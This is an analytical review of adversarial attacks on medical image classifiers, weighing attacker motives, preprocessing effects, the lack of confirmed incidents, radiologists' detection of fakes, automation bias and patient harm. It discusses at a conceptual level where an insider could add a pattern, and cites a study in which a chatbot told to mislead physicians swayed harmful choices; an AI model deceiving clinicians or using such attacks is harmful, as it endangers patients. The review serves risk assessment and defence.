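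With a universal perturbation, the attacker also doesn't have to inspect the scans, whereas CT-GAN has to find a suitable place for a tumour, or find all the existing tumours before it can remove them. This advantage is limited, because an attacker using an automated image-specific attack doesn't have to look at the scans either.

The computation saved by a universal pattern is not a decisive advantage either, because CT-GAN, despite its size, can alter a scan in milliseconds. It is harder to get into the hospital's systems and stay there unnoticed, and a universal pattern does little to help with that.

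A universal perturbation may even increase the risk of detection, because it leaves the same mark on every image. An investigator who obtained one altered image and its original could subtract one from the other to recover the pattern, then look for it in the rest of the archive. This search would not work if each image had been altered differently.

### Why not simply swap the files?

Someone who can alter a hospital's images often has simpler options than adversarial perturbations, such as replacing one patient's scan with another's, changing the written report, or locking the archive and demanding a ransom. Ransomware attacks are common. According to Healthcare in Europe, the FBI counted 460 on American healthcare organisations in 2025, more than in any other critical sector.

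Attackers of other machine learning systems behave in much the same way. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that abundant evidence shows real attackers use simple tactics. In one case study, they examined fake websites that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain. There were about 9,000 in July 2022 alone. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and in a small sample of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of the field.

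Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose whichever method takes the fewest resources, and that this rarely involves computing an adversarial example. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the computation takes fewer resources than building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious watermark. Universal perturbations are poorly suited to producing such attacks because they add the same pattern to every image.

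Image generators have since provided another simple route. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* reports a study, published in March 2026, in which 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them generated by ChatGPT or a specialised generator called RoentGen. Before they knew the study's purpose, only 41% of the radiologists spontaneously identified AI-generated images. The study's leader, Mickael Tordjman, warned of lawsuits over invented fractures. Someone planning such a lawsuit would not need access to a classifier or knowledge of how one works.

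The usual reply is that cruder methods are easier to detect. According to the 2018 preprint, retinal scans, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. A program could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones, or check whether someone had submitted the same body part before under another name. Either check could catch a swapped image, and the first might catch an invented one, but neither would catch a faint pattern added to a genuine image of the right patient. Another doctor who looked at the scan would see that a falsified report contradicted it, and attackers who demand a ransom reveal the attack themselves.

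The preprint also has some evidence that crude methods work less well on medical classifiers. As a control, the researchers cut pieces from the images that each classifier had most confidently assigned to the target class and pasted them onto other images. The classifiers were still right 68% to 92% of the time. With computed patches of the same size, accuracy fell below 1% when the attacker had the classifier's weights, and below 10% when the patch was computed on a separately trained network of the same design. An attacker who wants a particular answer from a classifier may therefore need to compute a patch rather than copy part of another image.

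Insiders committing fraud have a reason to alter images this way. A clinic that sends photographs to an insurer's classifier can't change the classifier's report, gains nothing by locking the archive, and has to expect an audit. It needs an image that looks genuine but produces a false answer, and adding a faint pattern to the photograph provides one. Because the clinic supplies the images itself, it doesn't need to break in, so the objection that stolen access has simpler uses doesn't apply.

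Most outsiders would have easier ways to get what they want than targeted universal perturbations. A criminal after money can use ransomware, and a saboteur who wants to harm patients can make visible changes to scans, which deceive doctors as well as software and leave a plausible record. The main exception is a saboteur who wants the harm to look like an accident. If a doctor later reviewed a scan in which the classifier had missed a cancer, the cancer would still be visible, and the miss would look like an ordinary software error. This could matter where a classifier works alone or decides which scans doctors read first, but few outsiders seem likely to want to hide the sabotage enough to do the extra work.

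The altered record looks intact, but its pixel values have changed, so a hospital that digitally signed images at the scanner and checked the signatures would detect the change.

### Would the pattern survive the journey?

Hospital software often resizes, crops or brightens an image before a classifier receives it. The main medical studies added their patterns to images already at the network's input size, so their success rates apply directly only to attacks made after these steps. A pattern added earlier could be changed by the processing.

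Common methods of shrinking an image replace groups of pixels with weighted averages. Apart from rounding, this treats the image x and the pattern ρ separately:

shrink(x + ρ) = shrink(x) + shrink(ρ).

The attack's success therefore depends on how well the pattern withstands averaging. Mirsky and colleagues mention chest X-rays of 2,000 by 3,000 pixels. Reducing one of these to 299 by 299 would merge about 67 pixels into each new one. If the pattern varied at random from pixel to pixel, most of the increases and decreases would cancel, leaving only about an eighth of its strength. A pattern that changed gradually across the image would keep nearly all of its strength.

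A simple contrast adjustment multiplies every pixel by a number a and adds another number b, which gives

a(x + ρ) + b = (ax + b) + aρ.

A simple contrast adjustment scales the adversarial pattern by the same factor as the image's contrast, so the pattern's relative strength stays the same. The pattern disappears only where the adjustment turns pixels completely black or white. Adjustments that change dark and bright areas differently would distort the pattern in ways that are hard to predict.

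Cropping shifts the pattern relative to the classifier's input, and may stretch it if the software enlarges the cropped image. Park and colleagues found that universal patterns for everyday photographs kept some of their effect when shifted, so moderate cropping would probably weaken a pattern without making it useless. The visible patches in the 2018 preprint still worked when randomly rotated, but that doesn't show that a faint pattern could work equally well.

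Lossless compression restores every pixel exactly, so it would leave the pattern intact. Lossy compression, such as ordinary JPEG, discards fine detail and would do the most damage to fine-grained patterns. Mirsky and colleagues say that medical scans are usually not compressed, so lossy compression is less of an obstacle to an attacker in a hospital than on the internet.

None of these steps looks like a dependable barrier, but together they could make an attack on full-size images much less successful than the published rates suggest. An attacker could avoid most of them by adding the pattern just before the image enters the network, which is where the published rates apply best. However, someone with that access would be inside the classifier's software and could probably change its answer directly, so they would have little need for the pattern.

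### Has anyone done it?

The public record contains no confirmed attack of this kind. In 2019, *Are AI algorithms vulnerable to manipulation by users?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reported that nobody had yet found such attacks in healthcare, although upcoding was rampant. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident in any field caused by adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their work when stating that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to hide a network intrusion.

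Lists of "real-world" attacks can include research. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposed cases, mostly from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE. Some were demonstrations by academics, who had attacked realistic or even working systems but meant no harm. A more recent entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Generated Deepfake X-Rays Deceive Radiologists and AI Systems* (2026), refers to the study of fake X-rays, although its title sounds like an attack on hospitals.

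The more familiar kind of insider exploits medical records without needing to change them. In June 2026, for example, the ICO (2026), Britain's data protection regulator, announced that it had cautioned a former health worker over a breach at the London Clinic. The worker had misused sensitive medical information and offered to disclose it for money.

One unsigned web page, AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, claims that a universal pattern was used to hide positive findings on several hundred chest X-rays at an English hospital trust. The attack was supposedly confirmed in May 2026. The page doesn't name the trust or the classifier's maker, and no regulator, hospital or established news organisation appears to have corroborated it. The account also seems inconsistent, since it says that the pattern produced confident negative answers but that the maker noticed it because too many scores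 were in the middle of the range. Without confirmation, the page is not good evidence that the attack took place.

The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence against large attacks than against small ones. If a pattern turned most of a hospital's X-rays positive or negative for months, someone would probably notice the change in the totals. A clinic that altered a few borderline photographs each week might never be noticed, and a hospital with no untouched copies of its images would have little to compare them with. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't prove a negative and call for research into how investigators could recognise adversarial examples after the fact. Data on radiology is especially scarce. In September 2026, Healthcare in Europe quoted Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of an American society for imaging informatics, as saying that there were no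 published figures on successful attacks of any kind against radiology departments.

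## Would a clinician notice?

A clinician would probably not see a faint universal pattern in an image, but might still notice that the classifier's answer was wrong. Neither ability is dependable. In separate studies, radiologists missed many altered images even when the changes were visible, and they often accepted wrong advice from software about unaltered images. Software is now certified in Europe to clear some images without a clinician looking at them, though few hospitals seem to use it that way yet.

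### Can radiologists recognise a fake?

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested both software and people on altered mammograms (breast X-rays). They trained a classifier to recognise breast cancer, then trained two other networks to edit the images, one to insert cancerous tissue and one to remove it. The edits reversed 251 of the classifier's 363 correct answers (69.1%). Removing cancer worked on 42 of 44 images (95.5%), and adding it worked on 209 of 319 (65.5%). The classifier already leaned towards "negative", missing 40% of the real cancers before any editing, which may explain part of the difference.

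Five breast radiologists then judged whether each of 436 mammograms, half of them edited, was real. Zhou and colleagues showed them 100 fakes beside the originals, with a third image marking the differences, then tested them again on 440 new mammograms. The table gives the percentages they judged correctly before and after this training.

| Experience in breast imaging | Fakes spotted, before / after | Real images accepted, before / after |
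|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29 / 30 | 94 / 85 |
| 13 years | 51 / 65 | 65 / 49 |
| 12 years | 35 / 51 | 100 / 97 |
| 7 years | 71 / 70 | 94 / 95 |
| Under 1 year | 44 / 27 | 61 / 65 |

The share of fakes spotted means little without the last column. The least experienced radiologist spotted 44% of the fakes but also did not accept 39% of the real images, so their performance was hardly better than guessing. Training clearly helped only the radiologist with 12 years of experience. The one with 13 years became more suspicious of real and fake images alike, and the least experienced got worse at spotting fakes.

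False suspicions would matter even more in a hospital, where nearly every image is genuine. The radiologist who spotted the most fakes caught 71% of them but failed to accept 6% of the real images. At those rates, if one image in 1,000 were fake, she would question more than 80 real images for each fake she caught.

The 2026 study of synthetic X-rays gave similar results with images generated entirely by software. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed the fakes unprompted. Once they knew that some of the X-rays were synthetic, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, according to SciTechDaily. Individual radiologists identified between 58% and 92% of the fakes made with ChatGPT. Years of experience made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better than others.

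A warning therefore helps, but many fakes still go unnoticed. Mirsky and colleagues likewise found that their CT-GAN lung scans misled radiologists even after a warning.

### Faint patterns leave the anatomy alone

These experiments tested whether people notice false anatomy, and a universal pattern doesn't add false anatomy. Mickael Tordjman, who led the synthetic X-ray study, says that fakes often look too perfect, with overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and lungs that are too symmetrical. A perturbed X-ray has none of these signs, because the bones and lungs are the patient's own. If the attacker adds the pattern between the archive and the classifier, the radiologist's copy doesn't contain it.

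No published study seems to have had radiologists look for universal patterns. The belief that people can't see them rests mainly on the size limits and on example pictures in the papers. A change of 5 brightness steps is hard to see at normal contrast, but radiologists often adjust the display so that a narrow band of brightness fills the whole range from black to white. Stretching a quarter of the range would turn 5 steps into 20. It would also magnify the ordinary grain of the image, so someone who didn't expect a pattern might mistake it for noise.

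People may also pay little attention to the kind of detail that sways a network. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) blurred mammograms to different degrees to remove fine detail. Ten radiologists and several neural networks looked for cancer in the same 720 examinations. For masses and other soft-tissue lesions, blurring had no measurable effect on the radiologists, but it made the networks less confident and worse at separating cancers from harmless findings. Much of the detail that only the networks used lay outside the areas the radiologists found most suspicious. For tiny calcium deposits, blurring impaired both the radiologists and the networks.

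This suggests how a pattern could change a network's answer without a radiologist noticing. But Makino and colleagues removed detail rather than adding a computed pattern. Fine detail also can't be the whole explanation, because Koga and Takemoto's black-box patterns consisted only of waves that change gradually across the image and still forced disease diagnoses.

### Does the wrong answer give it away?

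Zhou and colleagues argue that experts may find invisible noise easier to catch than edited anatomy. The noise changes the classifier's diagnosis but leaves the visible signs of disease unchanged, so a radiologist reading the image will see that the diagnosis doesn't match it. They didn't test this. Their radiologists judged only whether images were real, without making a diagnosis or seeing the classifier's output.

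The argument that a clinician would notice the error is convincing when the software labels an X-ray of plainly clear lungs "pneumonia". It is weaker for a borderline mole, where experts disagree about the right answer. It also assumes that a specialist looks at the image, forms an opinion and trusts that opinion over the software's output.

Even a radiologist who rejects a classifier's answer may not suspect an attack, because classifiers also make mistakes on unaltered images. At the vendor's threshold, the system that Rudolph and colleagues tested raised a false alert for 13.1% of outpatients without a consolidation, so a false alert caused by an attack would look like the others. Rejecting it would protect that patient, but the perturbation would stay in place.

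A long run of errors would be easier to notice, at least for false positives. If the system's errors were independent, chance alone would produce five false alerts in a row in about one in 26,000 groups of five patients without a consolidation. False negatives would stand out much less. The same system missed 46.8% of patients with a consolidation, so it would miss all five in about one in 45 groups. These patients are also rarer, so the misses would be spread over a longer time.

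### When the software is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in 27 radiologists who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

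RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones, though the very experienced group had only five members.

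This is strong evidence that wrong advice sways even experts, but the size of the effect may not carry over to practice. The study compares correct advice with wrong advice, so the gap includes any benefit from the correct suggestions. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated and that the researchers set its error rate.

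An attack would not reproduce the experiment's error rate of 12 in 40 either. An attacker who altered every image would make the classifier wrong far more often, and radiologists might stop trusting it. If the attacker altered only one image in a hundred, the classifier would keep its good reputation, and its few wrong answers might be more persuasive than those in the experiment.

A newer study used real mistakes made by commercial AI software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had 10 readers interpret mammograms without the software and then, six weeks later, with it. The software marked suspicious regions and gave each a score. On the 14 cancers it missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also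 looked at these images slightly less closely when using it.

This study comes closer to testing Zhou and colleagues' argument, because the images were genuine and the cancers were visible. Readers found most of the cancers unaided, but missed most of them when using software that failed to mark them. It was a pilot study of 60 cases, and they always used the software in the second round, so the order might have affected the result.

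Other experiments found smaller effects, especially when people answered before seeing the software's feedback. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants interpreted X-rays this way. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. Answering first may have protected them, although the task and the participants also differed from those in the mammogram studies.

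Some evidence suggests that radiologists trust software less than they trust one another. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined what second readers did after a first opinion from either a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%). The results show that radiologists can overrule software despite a tendency toward automation bias.

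Dratsch suggests showing users how confident the system is, so that they know when to doubt it. That should help with ordinary errors on difficult images, where the scores are often close. In an attack, it could make the wrong answer more convincing, because a targeted pattern works by raising the score of the chosen class.

Wrong advice also swayed doctors in an experiment with a different kind of system, a chatbot that argues its case. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) report in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* that 225 physicians made harmful choices at 49% of the targeted decision points when the AI was told to mislead them, and at 2% when it was told to help.

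### False alarms and false reassurance

If the software wrongly marks a region, the radiologist can look there and find nothing, whereas a false negative gives them no place to look. Chen and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. On the 14 normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity was 21% without its help and 39% with it. The researchers advise vendors to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because people may dismiss false alarms.

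That improvement might disappear under an attack. In one example from the study, the software marked three regions on a normal mammogram with scores of 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious region when reading alone, but only two did with the software. The low scores may have reassured the readers. An attacker who wanted the software to report cancer would try to push the score as high as possible.

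False alarms can also mislead readers, particularly inexperienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on scans of blood vessels in the brain. Some scans contained harmless variations that the software had wrongly flagged as aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that wrongly raised the level of suspicion.

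In the aneurysm study, the software's false positives were real structures that resembled disease. A universal perturbation makes the classifier report disease that no structure in the image supports, so an experienced reader should find that kind of false positive easier to reject. A beginner on a night shift might still defer to the classifier.

Experience seems to protect less well against false reassurance. When radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's output, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. The researchers describe this as possible "passive reassurance". A clinician reassured this way has little reason to look again and can miss the mismatch that Zhou and colleagues rely on.

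### Who looks at an image that the AI calls normal?

A clinician can notice a mismatch only by looking at the image, and hospitals give AI several roles that differ in this respect.

| Role of the AI | If it calls the image normal | If it flags the image |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The usual clinician reads it | The usual clinician reads it |
| Queue manager | A radiologist reads it later | A radiologist reads it sooner |
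| Sorter in breast screening | One radiologist reads it | Two radiologists read it |
| Replacement for the second reader | One radiologist reads it | One radiologist reads it, and a further review can settle disagreements |
| Autonomous clearing | Nobody reads it | At least one radiologist reads it |

Hospitals and clinics already use AI for advice and to manage queues. SimonMed (2026), an American company whose study covered more than 200 imaging centres, lets software reorder radiologists' worklists. It reports that the average wait for a report on an X-ray showing a fracture fell from about two days to under eight hours. A Spanish regional hospital uses similar triage for chest X-rays in its emergency department, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *SERAM 2026* (2026). When AI manages the queue, a pattern aimed at "normal" would move a sick patient back, but a radiologist would still read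 the image eventually.

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and AI is starting to reduce that number. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, software sent low-risk mammograms to one reader instead of two. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that women in the AI group had about 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings. The researchers said their results don't support replacing health professionals. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a British trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites that is now testing AI in place of the second reader.

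These arrangements improve screening when the software works properly, but they remove one of the people who might catch a forced false negative. The remaining radiologist would have to find the cancer alone, possibly after the software had rated the image low-risk.

When software reports a screening mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it, which is called autonomous clearing, no radiologist is there to notice an altered image. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced the first European certification for software that does this. The certificate covers only organised screening, not patients with symptoms, and a radiologist must still read every mammogram the software doesn't classify as clearly normal. According to MedTech Dive, more than half of Germany's organised breast screening already uses Vara's software, with over 250,000 screenings a month. That figure covers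 all uses of the software, and Vara says that programmes will not adopt autonomous clearing "tomorrow".

The evidence for clearing mammograms this way is still limited. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, notes that Vara's best-known study tested a different mode, in which AI supported radiologists. A Spanish trial published in 2026 came closer, comparing standard double reading with a strategy in which software cleared low-risk mammograms. The strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, but it also called back 14.8% more women, according to the abstract reproduced by the Institut national du cancer. All 31,301 women also had standard double reading, according to ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, so none of them had to depend on the software alone.

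Vara's software includes a monitoring system that tracks each site's cancer detection and recall rates, and returns the site to full human reading if the rates leave set limits. A pattern that made the software label nearly every mammogram "normal" would probably trigger this, but one added to a few images a week might not change the rates enough, and no radiologist would read those images.

Chest X-rays are at a similar stage. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, has European certification for software that reports normal chest X-rays autonomously. In tests on about 20,000 X-rays at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, the software could clear 15% to 20% of them. The hospital uses it but has not let it report alone, because the hospital believes the law requires a physician to validate each result. Radiologists there can still catch a false "normal" if they read the image rather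 than simply approve the software's result.

IDx-DR, which the FDA approved in 2018, checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist interpreting the image. An adversarial pattern that forced a negative result would not have to fool a human reader.

In the United States, companies and hospital managers are pushing to give AI a larger role in radiology too. In June, software from Aidoc (2026) that drafts chest X-ray reports received a designation meant to speed up its regulatory review, though a clinician would still approve each report. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's 11 public hospitals, wants to go further by having radiologists see only the images that AI flags as abnormal. Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* quotes him as saying that this would require a regulatory challenge. It also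 quotes Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, as warning that reading by AI alone would immediately harm and kill patients.

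## What does a wrong result do to a patient?

Nobody appears to have measured harm to patients from an attack with a universal pattern, and there is no confirmed attack to study. The available evidence comes from ordinary errors in screening and diagnosis. It suggests that a false positive usually leads to weeks of worry, further tests and sometimes a needless biopsy, while a false negative can lead to lost eyesight or a life shortened by years. Errors caused by a universal pattern would differ from ordinary ones, and some would be harder to correct.

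### Worry, tests and needless biopsies

Mammography offers the best evidence on false positives, because researchers can follow large numbers of healthy women after screening. Miglioretti (2024), in *False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography*, writes that 50% to 60% of American women who have a mammogram every year can expect at least one false positive within ten years. Between 7% and 12% will have a biopsy that finds no cancer. Screening every two years nearly halves these figures.

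A biopsy can leave physical effects. Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed 126 Norwegian women, 30 of whom had had a biopsy. Eight of the 30 had breast pain and ten had reduced sexual sensitivity. Most breast biopsies now use a needle, so these effects are probably less common.

*Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography* (Brodersen and Siersma, 2013) followed 272 Danish women with false positives for three years, alongside 174 women with breast cancer and 864 with normal results. While they waited for further tests, the women with false positives were almost as anxious as those who turned out to have cancer. On an 18-point scale, they scored nearly 6 points higher than women with normal results. The gap shrank to 2.4 points a month after the all-clear and to 0.9 points after three years.

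After three years, the women with false positives still scored worse than women with normal results on all 12 outcomes in the questionnaire, including sleep, mood and worry about breast cancer. Only four differences passed the study's strict test of statistical significance. *Long term psychosocial consequences of false positive screening* (2023) found a similar pattern in Danish women after 12 to 14 years, but only one of 14 differences was statistically significant. The distress seems to be severe at first and then fade a great deal, though perhaps not completely.

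Other studies have found only a temporary rise in anxiety. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* suggests that differences in the questionnaires may explain the disagreement. The European studies used questionnaires about the consequences of breast screening, while an American study measured anxiety in general. A woman can worry about breast cancer for years without being anxious in general. Consistent with this, Gram and colleagues found that after 18 months, 29% of the women with false positives were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of those with negative results, but both groups reported the same quality of life.

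Correcting the error quickly may not prevent the lasting effects. In *Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography*, Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen (2015) compared women cleared at their first follow-up visit with women who had waited longer, some for more than 120 days. The groups did not differ significantly in later distress, but with only 272 women split into several groups, a modest difference would be hard to detect.

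### Do they come back for the next screening?

A false positive can also lead to a missed cancer later, if it puts the patient off screening. The largest study, which I.M. Matters' *False-positive mammograms linked with reduced uptake of future screening* (2024) describes, covered 3.5 million mammograms from more than a million American women. Almost 10% of the mammograms were false positives. Miglioretti, who led the study, gives the share of women who returned within 30 months:

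| Result of the mammogram | Returned for screening |
|---|---|
| Correct negative | 77% |
| False positive, with advice to have a biopsy | 67% |
| False positive, with advice to repeat the mammogram in six months | 61% |
| The same six-month advice after two screenings in a row | 56% |

Surprisingly, the drop was bigger among women given the milder advice to wait six months for another mammogram than among those advised to have a biopsy. This may be because the wait left them without the answer a biopsy gives. Some may also have felt that the extra mammogram replaced their next screening.

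The effect appears smaller in some other data. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) cites population figures in which women were about 3% less likely to return after a false positive. Squillace, Pizzi and colleagues (2021) report in *Subsequent attendance in a breast cancer screening program after a false-positive result* that 80.2% of 4,847 women in Bologna with false positives attended the next round. That figure alone doesn't show how many would have attended without a false positive.

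In the population data, women who skipped screening had about three times the odds of a cancer diagnosis between screening rounds. This probably overstates the harm, because screening can't find a cancer in someone who doesn't attend. Still, a cancer found through symptoms has often had longer to grow.

### What a missed disease costs

Much of the evidence on false negatives concerns patients who were treated late. Hanna, King and colleagues (2020), in *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay*, combined 34 studies of seven types of cancer, with almost 1.3 million patients. Each four-week delay in surgery was associated with a 6% to 8% relative increase in the risk of death. For breast cancer, Hanna and colleagues assume that 12% of patients die even without a delay, so an 8% increase means about 10 more deaths per 1,000 patients for a four-week delay, and about 30 more for a 12-week delay.

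The effect of delay may differ between cancers. *Quantifying the impact of treatment delays on breast cancer survival outcomes* (2025) found a 12% higher risk of death for each four-week delay, while *No detectable impact of short-term treatment delays on lung cancer survival* (2025) found no clear effect even after 12 weeks. None of these analyses can fully separate the effect of a delay from the effects of whatever caused it. Doctors may treat the sickest patients first, which hides the harm of waiting. Frail patients may also wait longer because they aren't fit for surgery, which makes waiting look more harmful than it is.

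These studies mostly measure delay from diagnosis. A patient with a false negative has no diagnosis, so nobody is arranging treatment, and the delay can easily exceed 16 weeks, the longest that Hanna and colleagues' estimates cover.

Reassurance can make the delay longer. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviewed 19 studies of people who had gone to a doctor with symptoms and been told they didn't have cancer. Some later dismissed new or returning symptoms as harmless, and others stayed away because they felt the doctor had not taken them seriously. Among the 242 people with bowel cancer in one of the studies, those who first received another diagnosis waited 10.2 months for the correct one, compared with 2.4 months for the rest.

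Most of the 19 studies were small and asked cancer patients to recall why they had waited, so they mostly left out people who, after an all-clear, returned promptly or never became ill. The review shows that false reassurance happens, but not how often.

### Melanoma, retinal disease and pneumonia

How long a forced error lasts depends on what happens next. The table assumes that a doctor at first acts on the classifier's answer.

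| Forced result | What would expose it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless mole called melanoma | Biopsy | About four to five weeks |
| Melanoma called a harmless mole | A change that the patient notices | Often nine months or more |
| Healthy retina called neovascularisation | A specialist's examination | Ideally within two weeks |
| Neovascularisation called normal | Another examination, or loss of vision | Weeks to months |
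| Clear chest called pneumonia | Examination and laboratory tests | Hours to days, or never |
| Pneumonia called normal | Worsening symptoms | Usually days |

After a false positive for melanoma, a doctor removes the mole and a pathologist examines it under a microscope, a test that the adversarial pattern can't affect. *Differences in cutaneous melanoma treatment and patient satisfaction* reports median waits of 5 to 16 days for the removal and another 14 to 29 days for the pathology report, depending on the type of clinic. The patient has a scar and about a month of fear, but normally avoids cancer treatment.

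A false negative can mean that a patient gets no biopsy and the correct diagnosis comes months later. In *Years of life lost in patients with a false-negative diagnosis*, Garbe, Keim and colleagues (2026) studied 9,063 German melanoma patients, 206 of whom had first received a false-negative diagnosis. In 106 of these cases, the doctor had judged the growth harmless without a biopsy, and the correct diagnosis came a median of 19 months later. *Initial misdiagnosis of melanoma located on the foot* found a median delay of about nine months.

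After ten years, 62.1% of patients with false negatives had not died of melanoma, compared with 85.0% of other patients. Garbe and colleagues estimate that a false negative shortened a patient's life by an average of 8.2 years, or 6.9 years by another method.

Those figures probably overstate the harm an attack would do to a typical patient. Almost half of the false negatives were biopsies that a pathologist had misread, and these were discovered only when the cancer returned or spread, so misread melanomas that did neither would not have been counted. More than half of the growths that doctors had not biopsied were on the hands or feet, where melanoma has a worse outlook. But even after adjusting for location, age and sex, Garbe and colleagues found about twice the risk of death from melanoma after a false negative, so the delay itself may well do serious harm.

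Evidence on treatment delays also suggests that missing a diagnosis for this long matters. *What is Elective Oncologic Surgery in the Time of COVID-19?* describes a study of 153,219 American melanoma patients in which survival was clearly worse only after delays of 90 days or more, although for the earliest stage it fell with each additional month of delay. A false negative can harm patients with early melanoma the most, because prompt surgery usually cures them.

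Patients may also feel safe for too long. In the interview study *‘This isn't what mine looked like’*, 11 melanoma patients said that a health professional had earlier reassured them about the same growth. One man recalled, "I sort of took me eye off the ball." Seven of the 11 had thicker melanomas when they were diagnosed.

Eye clinics already see many false positives for neovascularisation. In *The quality, accuracy and appropriateness of UK optometric age‐related macular degeneration referrals* (2025), specialists who examined the patients found that 60.1% of optometrists' referrals for this disease were wrong. According to *Specialized curricula for training vision language models in retinal image analysis*, British guidelines call for treatment within two weeks, so a specialist should see the patient quickly.

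The specialist has several ways to find the error. *Fluid as a critical biomarker in neovascular age-related macular degeneration management* recommends looking at the whole stack of cross-sections and, in many cases, adding another kind of image, such as photographs taken after an injection of dye. A clinic that relied on the classifier instead might inject a drug into a healthy eye, and the injection carries a small risk of infection.

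A forced "normal" would be harder to discover because the attack affects the most sensitive of the usual tests. Sivaprasad, Banister and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Monitoring Tests of Fellow Eyes*, monitored 552 people with the disease in one eye to see which tests detected it in the other. Retinal cross-sections detected 91.7% of new cases, an examination of the back of the eye 53.8%, and an eye chart 30.0%. Only 4.2% of the patients with new disease had reported that their vision was much worse.

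The participants attended clinics often, so doctors caught many cases before symptoms became obvious. A patient whom the classifier had cleared would eventually notice a problem, but the damage might be permanent by then. Ziemssen, Agostini and colleagues (2022), in *A model to quantify the influence of treatment patterns and optimize outcomes*, estimate that patients lose an average of 2.5 letters on an eye chart after a two-week delay in treatment and about 4 after a four-week delay. Each line has five letters. The estimates come from a model, and several of the authors worked for Novartis, which sells the drug in question.

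Pneumonia develops faster, and doctors rarely diagnose it from an X-ray alone. If a patient has normal blood tests, clear-sounding lungs and no fever or cough, a forced "pneumonia" result looks doubtful within hours. If the forced result is "COVID-19", a swab test can contradict it within a day or two. A patient with a heavy cold is more likely to receive unnecessary antibiotics. They would probably recover anyway, and both patient and doctor might credit the antibiotics and never discover the error.

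When an adversarial pattern makes a classifier miss pneumonia, the patient's symptoms are the main safeguard. Someone who becomes more breathless will usually seek help again within days. That may be too late for a frail patient who needed treatment on the first day. Older people also don't always have the typical fever and cough.

### How forced errors differ from ordinary ones

An ordinary error affects one patient, but a pattern added to the images in a hospital's archive could affect everyone whose images pass through it. Most of the patients misdiagnosed as a result would otherwise have had the right answer. When Hirano and colleagues used such a pattern to push the Inception V3 chest classifier towards "normal", it missed roughly 249 pneumonia cases, at least 236 of which it had classified correctly without the pattern.

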